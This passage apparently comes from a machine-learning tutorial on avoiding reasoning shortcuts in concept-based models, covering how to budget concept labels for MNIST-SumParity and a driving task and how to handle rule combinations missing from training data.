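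When labelling concepts, covering all of them matters more than the total number of labels. Suppose a builder can label 300 digits for MNIST-SumParity. Labelling only 3s and 4s would leave the parity shortcut intact. Labelling twenty images of each digit would use 200 labels and train the model to separate all ten. The builder should keep the other 100 out of training and use them to test the model. If it reads 95 of them correctly, its true accuracy is probably between about 89 and 98 per cent.

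In the driving task, the builder can reduce the labelling work by annotating only the concepts that the rule allows the model to confuse. Labelling "pedestrian" and "red light" in 1,000 images takes 2,000 judgements, compared with 21,000 for all 21 concepts. When the rule is known, an ensemble such as BEARS can help find these concepts, because its members disagree about them. A foundation model can draft the labels, but people should check them most carefully where two concepts lead to the same answer, because errors there will not show up in task performance.

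For the rule, the builder should list the combinations missing from the training data. If the training data has no even-odd pairs, 25 of the 100 cells in the parity table are undetermined, and a person who knows the task can fill them in without looking at an image. If a person can do this for every combination, they should write the rule themselves and let the model learn only the concepts.

Often they cannot, because nobody knew the rule, which is why the model had to learn it. They can then either collect real cases of the missing combinations or mark those cells as unknown and have the model decline to answer when it reaches one. Declining requires no labels, but it works only if the extractor recognizes the combination correctly.
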